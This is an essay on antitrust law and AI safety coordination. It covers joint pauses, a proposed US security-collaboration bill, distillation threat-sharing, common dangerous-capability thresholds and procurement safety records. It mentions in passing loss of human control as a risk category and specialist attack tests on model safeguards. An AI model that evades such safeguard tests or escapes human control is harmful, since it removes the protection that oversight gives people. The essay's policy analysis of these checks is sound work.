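Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements "per se", including those between competitors to limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore condemn it without considering whether the models were dangerous.

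Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had neither bought nor sold the product. But a lab's lawyers may not want to spend years in court to find out, especially since a losing company can owe three times the damages.

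Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement is exempt if the companies show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place. Labs could argue that a safer model is a better product, but a joint pause might fail the last condition if all the leading labs took part.

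A joint technical standard is much easier to defend legally than a joint limit on release. Suppose four labs agree on a common way to test whether a model writes malware. Customers can compare the products, and each lab still decides what to sell and when. If the labs instead agree not to release any model with strong hacking skills before March, customers lose a product that one lab might have sold them in January. The common test could still cause legal trouble if the labs used it to shut out a rival, for instance by basing it on software that only they own.

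Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction: it is fairly safe for labs to exchange technical details of threats and defences, but riskier to discuss release timing, training investment or deployment conditions. A deployment norm mostly concerns the riskier subjects.

Felstead compares several designs for a pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table also includes the legal mandate he suggests.

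| Design | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each lab has its own contract with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product | The auditor needs access to every lab |
| The labs promise each other to pause | High; a court may condemn it per se | Lawyers may advise against signing |
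| A law requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Features such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

### Attempts at legal protection

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now also called. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals,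 and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

The lawsuit looks weak on the public evidence, because the leaders endorsed an idea without agreeing on a speed or a date. But an essay and some replies were enough to prompt it, so lawyers have reason to worry about anything more specific.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

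New guidance would be a more modest remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In its comments, the International Center for Law & Economics asked the agencies to restore a safe harbour for companies whose combined market share is no more than 20%. That would help small developers work together, but the leading labs would probably exceed the limit.

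Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which matters when the technology changes quickly. But guidance only describes how federal agencies intend to act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that guidance does not stop customers or state governments from suing.

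A bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would provide that protection. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft of a model by a hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a loss of human control. Companies could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If sued, companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The government could still ask a court to stop a plan that seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

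The bill has bipartisan sponsors, and Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). An article in Just Security also makes a strong case for the bill, though its writers advised the sponsors on the text.

The bill's rules on joint delays deserve more scrutiny. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but would not need its approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. A customer waiting for a product might therefore never learn that its suppliers had agreed to hold it back. The bill's protection for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but the bill lists no such exclusions for joint delays. A court would have to catch abuses by asking whether the purpose of a delay was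 really security.

The bill would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not on the bill's list of risks. Labs that agreed to refuse a contract term allowing any lawful use would have no protection under the bill, and a court might call their refusal a boycott.

### What labs tell each other

The leading labs already have a place to talk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical reports on safety and helps its members share information. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up.

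The Forum's members have been cautious even about distillation, a threat they all face, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on an industrial scale through deceptive accounts. If a competitor spreads its requests over thousands of accounts at three labs, each lab sees only part of the pattern. The labs could spot more of it by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and coded versions of the prompts.

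Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they had not discussed how to counter it. According to Just Security, researchers at different labs often cannot simply call each other about a newly discovered danger, because their lawyers would first need time to study the facts.

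Antitrust law is probably not the only obstacle. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from legal protection, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit genuine safety collaboration. Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since describing a safeguard in detail may reveal how the model works or help an attacker get round it. Legal protection would remove one excuse for not sharing, but a lab could still withhold a method that gives it an advantage.

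This secrecy also weakens promises such as Anthropic's to match a rival's better protections.

### A common threshold, step by step

Even labs that wanted to share their results would have trouble comparing them, because they define dangerous capabilities differently. Anterola and colleagues proposed a procedure of roughly six steps for translating the definitions into a common minimum. Their fullest example is cyberattacks.

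1. **Compare the wording.** Work out whether each company's threshold refers to what a model can do or to how much harm it would add.
2. **Model the attacks.** Divide attackers into tiers, from unskilled criminals to states. For each kind of attack, estimate the expected yearly harm.
3. **Choose a test.** It should be hard enough that models do not already ace it, outsiders should have validated it, and it should resemble the real danger. They chose a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps.
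4. **Set the minimum.** A model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete the whole attack. Every lab must use the same test software and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.
5. **Adjust for the release.** Multiply the added harm by a figure for how exposed the model is. The figure is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher for open weights.
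6. **Check the safeguards.** Ask auditors to measure, for example, how often identity checks admit the wrong people.

Two models from April 2026 show how this would work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. No earlier model had completed it. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" under its framework and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. The common minimum would have required both companies to act. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, so the companies differed less in practice than in their rules.

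A single success is enough to meet the rule for deciding when a model can complete the attack, although Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent this. They require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, it is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a 1% success rate would have about a 10% chance of meeting the rule in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Labs would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts as well as the test, or choose a minimum success rate above zero.

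The dollar estimates are much less certain than the test results. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, though the figure could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public access, and nobody has shown that vetting users achieves this.

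The $1 billion comes from SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but that definition refers to a single incident, whereas most of the estimated $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The estimate also leaves out the help the same model would give defenders. It is useful for showing what an auditor would need to measure, but not accurate enough to decide whether a lab may release a model.

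For biological weapons, the procedure stops at the third step because no existing test is hard enough, validated by several companies, and broad enough to cover the whole process from planning to release. Similar wording has not solved the problem either. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the company's lower threshold for these weapons.

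The third area is AI that speeds up AI research, where Anterola and colleagues measure progress rather than harm. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up for "several months". If that means three months, a lab makes 15 months of progress in that time, so it gains an extra year under either threshold.

One proposal is to make a fivefold speed-up over at least three months the common minimum, because it takes a more capable model to trigger this threshold and all three leading companies have in effect accepted it. By the proposal's calculation, Anthropic's models improved by about 43.6 points a year on a composite index of test scores between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That was about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, so it did not reach the threshold. The measure detects a speed-up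 only after the better model exists, and a company could lower its score by delaying a release unless auditors could see the model earlier.

### The White House accord and the audit laws

A common threshold needs someone to enforce it across companies, and Anterola and colleagues found no existing body that could. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework can comply in full.

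Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible arrangements, but the companies signed voluntarily and agreed to police themselves. If an auditor found that a signatory had ignored its own safety rules, the accord would give nobody the power to fine it or block a release.

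The accord may have given OpenAI another reason to bring in outside evaluators in November. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and "no real enforcement".

State laws on audits, such as Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, could eventually provide some of the missing checks. The two California laws regulate auditors without requiring audits, so a lab can still decline an audit unless another law or a contract requires it. A government purchasing rule could require audits for vendors.

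Labs increasingly ask for legislation. On 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. A law of this kind could punish labs that broke the rules and would spare labs from having to agree with each other on what the rules should be. But it would cover only developers within reach of the country that passed it.

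### Developers outside the agreement

Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped shrink the lead to 4 to 6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in cyber capabilities, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If these estimates are right, American labs that hold back a dangerous capability give defenders only months to prepare.

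Distillation links the two groups of developers. A restricted release can delay it by giving competitors fewer ways to question the model. But a competitor may need access to only one of several similar models, so one American lab that releases widely could undo the restraint of the others. Restrictions are also imperfect. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, despite Anthropic's precautions.

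Most deployment norms stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer control how people use or retrain the model. A norm for open-weight developers therefore has to apply mainly before release. For example, they could agree to keep the weights private if testers can bring out a dangerous capability by training the model further.

Some Chinese developers, including Zhipu AI, had already signed the voluntary Seoul commitments. But the American proposals of 2026 gave Chinese developers less reason to join, because Amodei openly sought to slow China's progress in his September essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism is self-interested but fair,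 since few developers would join an agreement meant partly to hold them back.

### The case against common norms

Some critics worry that a common norm would fix a poor standard too early. The proposed minimum for AI research is a good example. Labs could more than double their speed, as Anthropic seems to have done, and still be well below it, because it was chosen to be a line that every company had already accepted. The proposal's defense is that a minimum leaves each company free to be stricter. That is formally true, but a lab under pressure to release may find it harder to justify a stricter rule once the industry has declared a weaker one sufficient.

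Wasi and colleagues suggest dividing standards into separate parts with numbered versions, so that the people who write them can replace one part without reopening the rest. This would help with technical updates, such as replacing a test that has become too easy. It would help less with making a standard stricter, because companies that had built their products around the old version would have reason to resist the change.

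David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb fixed costs that would be too much for the many businesses with small custom models. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, a lab with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.003% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%.

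Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download and modify them. A rule based on capability would address much of both concerns. A company that adapts a model to sort invoices would need only a cheap screening test, while a small company whose model could carry out cyberattacks would face the full audit. Regulators would have to keep the test cheap to avoid the burden that Sacks fears.

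Ferguson worries that leading companies want rules to protect them from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

Whether a rule protects the leading labs from competition depends on whom it holds back. A compulsory wait between generations of the most advanced models mainly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up, so it protects the leaders poorly. An expensive licence for every new developer would protect them much better. Joint control over release dates could also protect them, even if they slowed down, because each would know that the others could not surprise it with a better product. The critics' case is therefore strongest against private agreements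 and costly entry rules, and weaker against a public limit that falls mostly on the largest labs.

### A common safety record for public buyers

Large public buyers could encourage common norms without any agreement among labs. A government could buy only from vendors that fill in the machine-readable file Wasi and colleagues propose, and each vendor would do so separately. This should carry little antitrust risk, because the customer sets the requirement and each lab still decides what to release.

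However, their file is poorly suited to addressing catastrophic misuse, because a model could do well on bias, energy use and data sources and still explain how to make a pathogen. The proposal includes optional security entries, such as checks for tampering with the training data, but these do not show how often the model's safeguards fail.

A public buyer could keep the format and add entries about safeguards. For the city that wanted a coding assistant, part of the record might look like this.

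| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 4.2, with the filters that customers get |
| Requests for malware | 300 attempts, no failures |
| Legitimate security requests | 300 attempts, 4 refusals |
| Attack by specialists | Two people for 40 hours each; first success after 31 hours |
| Tester | An outside laboratory that the vendor paid |
| Known gaps | No tests in languages other than English |

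The city's software could reject a record for the wrong version or flag a rise in failures since the previous record. A small vendor could link to the record of the model it builds on instead of guessing how the developer trained it. Wasi and colleagues already require something similar for distilled models, whose documentation must name the model they were distilled from, though a company that secretly distilled a rival's model would presumably leave that entry blank.

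The figures would be only as reliable as the underlying tests, so buyers would need a shared set of secret test questions and an independent body to administer them. The record would also be much less useful if GSA, California and European cities each required a different version. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can turn a standard into a barrier by tying it to their own software or making compliance expensive, so the format should be open and the basic tests cheap.

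Public buyers could start with a short record for one type of product, such as coding assistants, and publish the results. That would be much easier than negotiating a joint limit on release, and private customers could use the same information. The record would not cover developers that never sell to governments, and it would not stop a vendor from dropping a safeguard. But buyers could see the change in the next version's record and decide whether to keep paying for the product.
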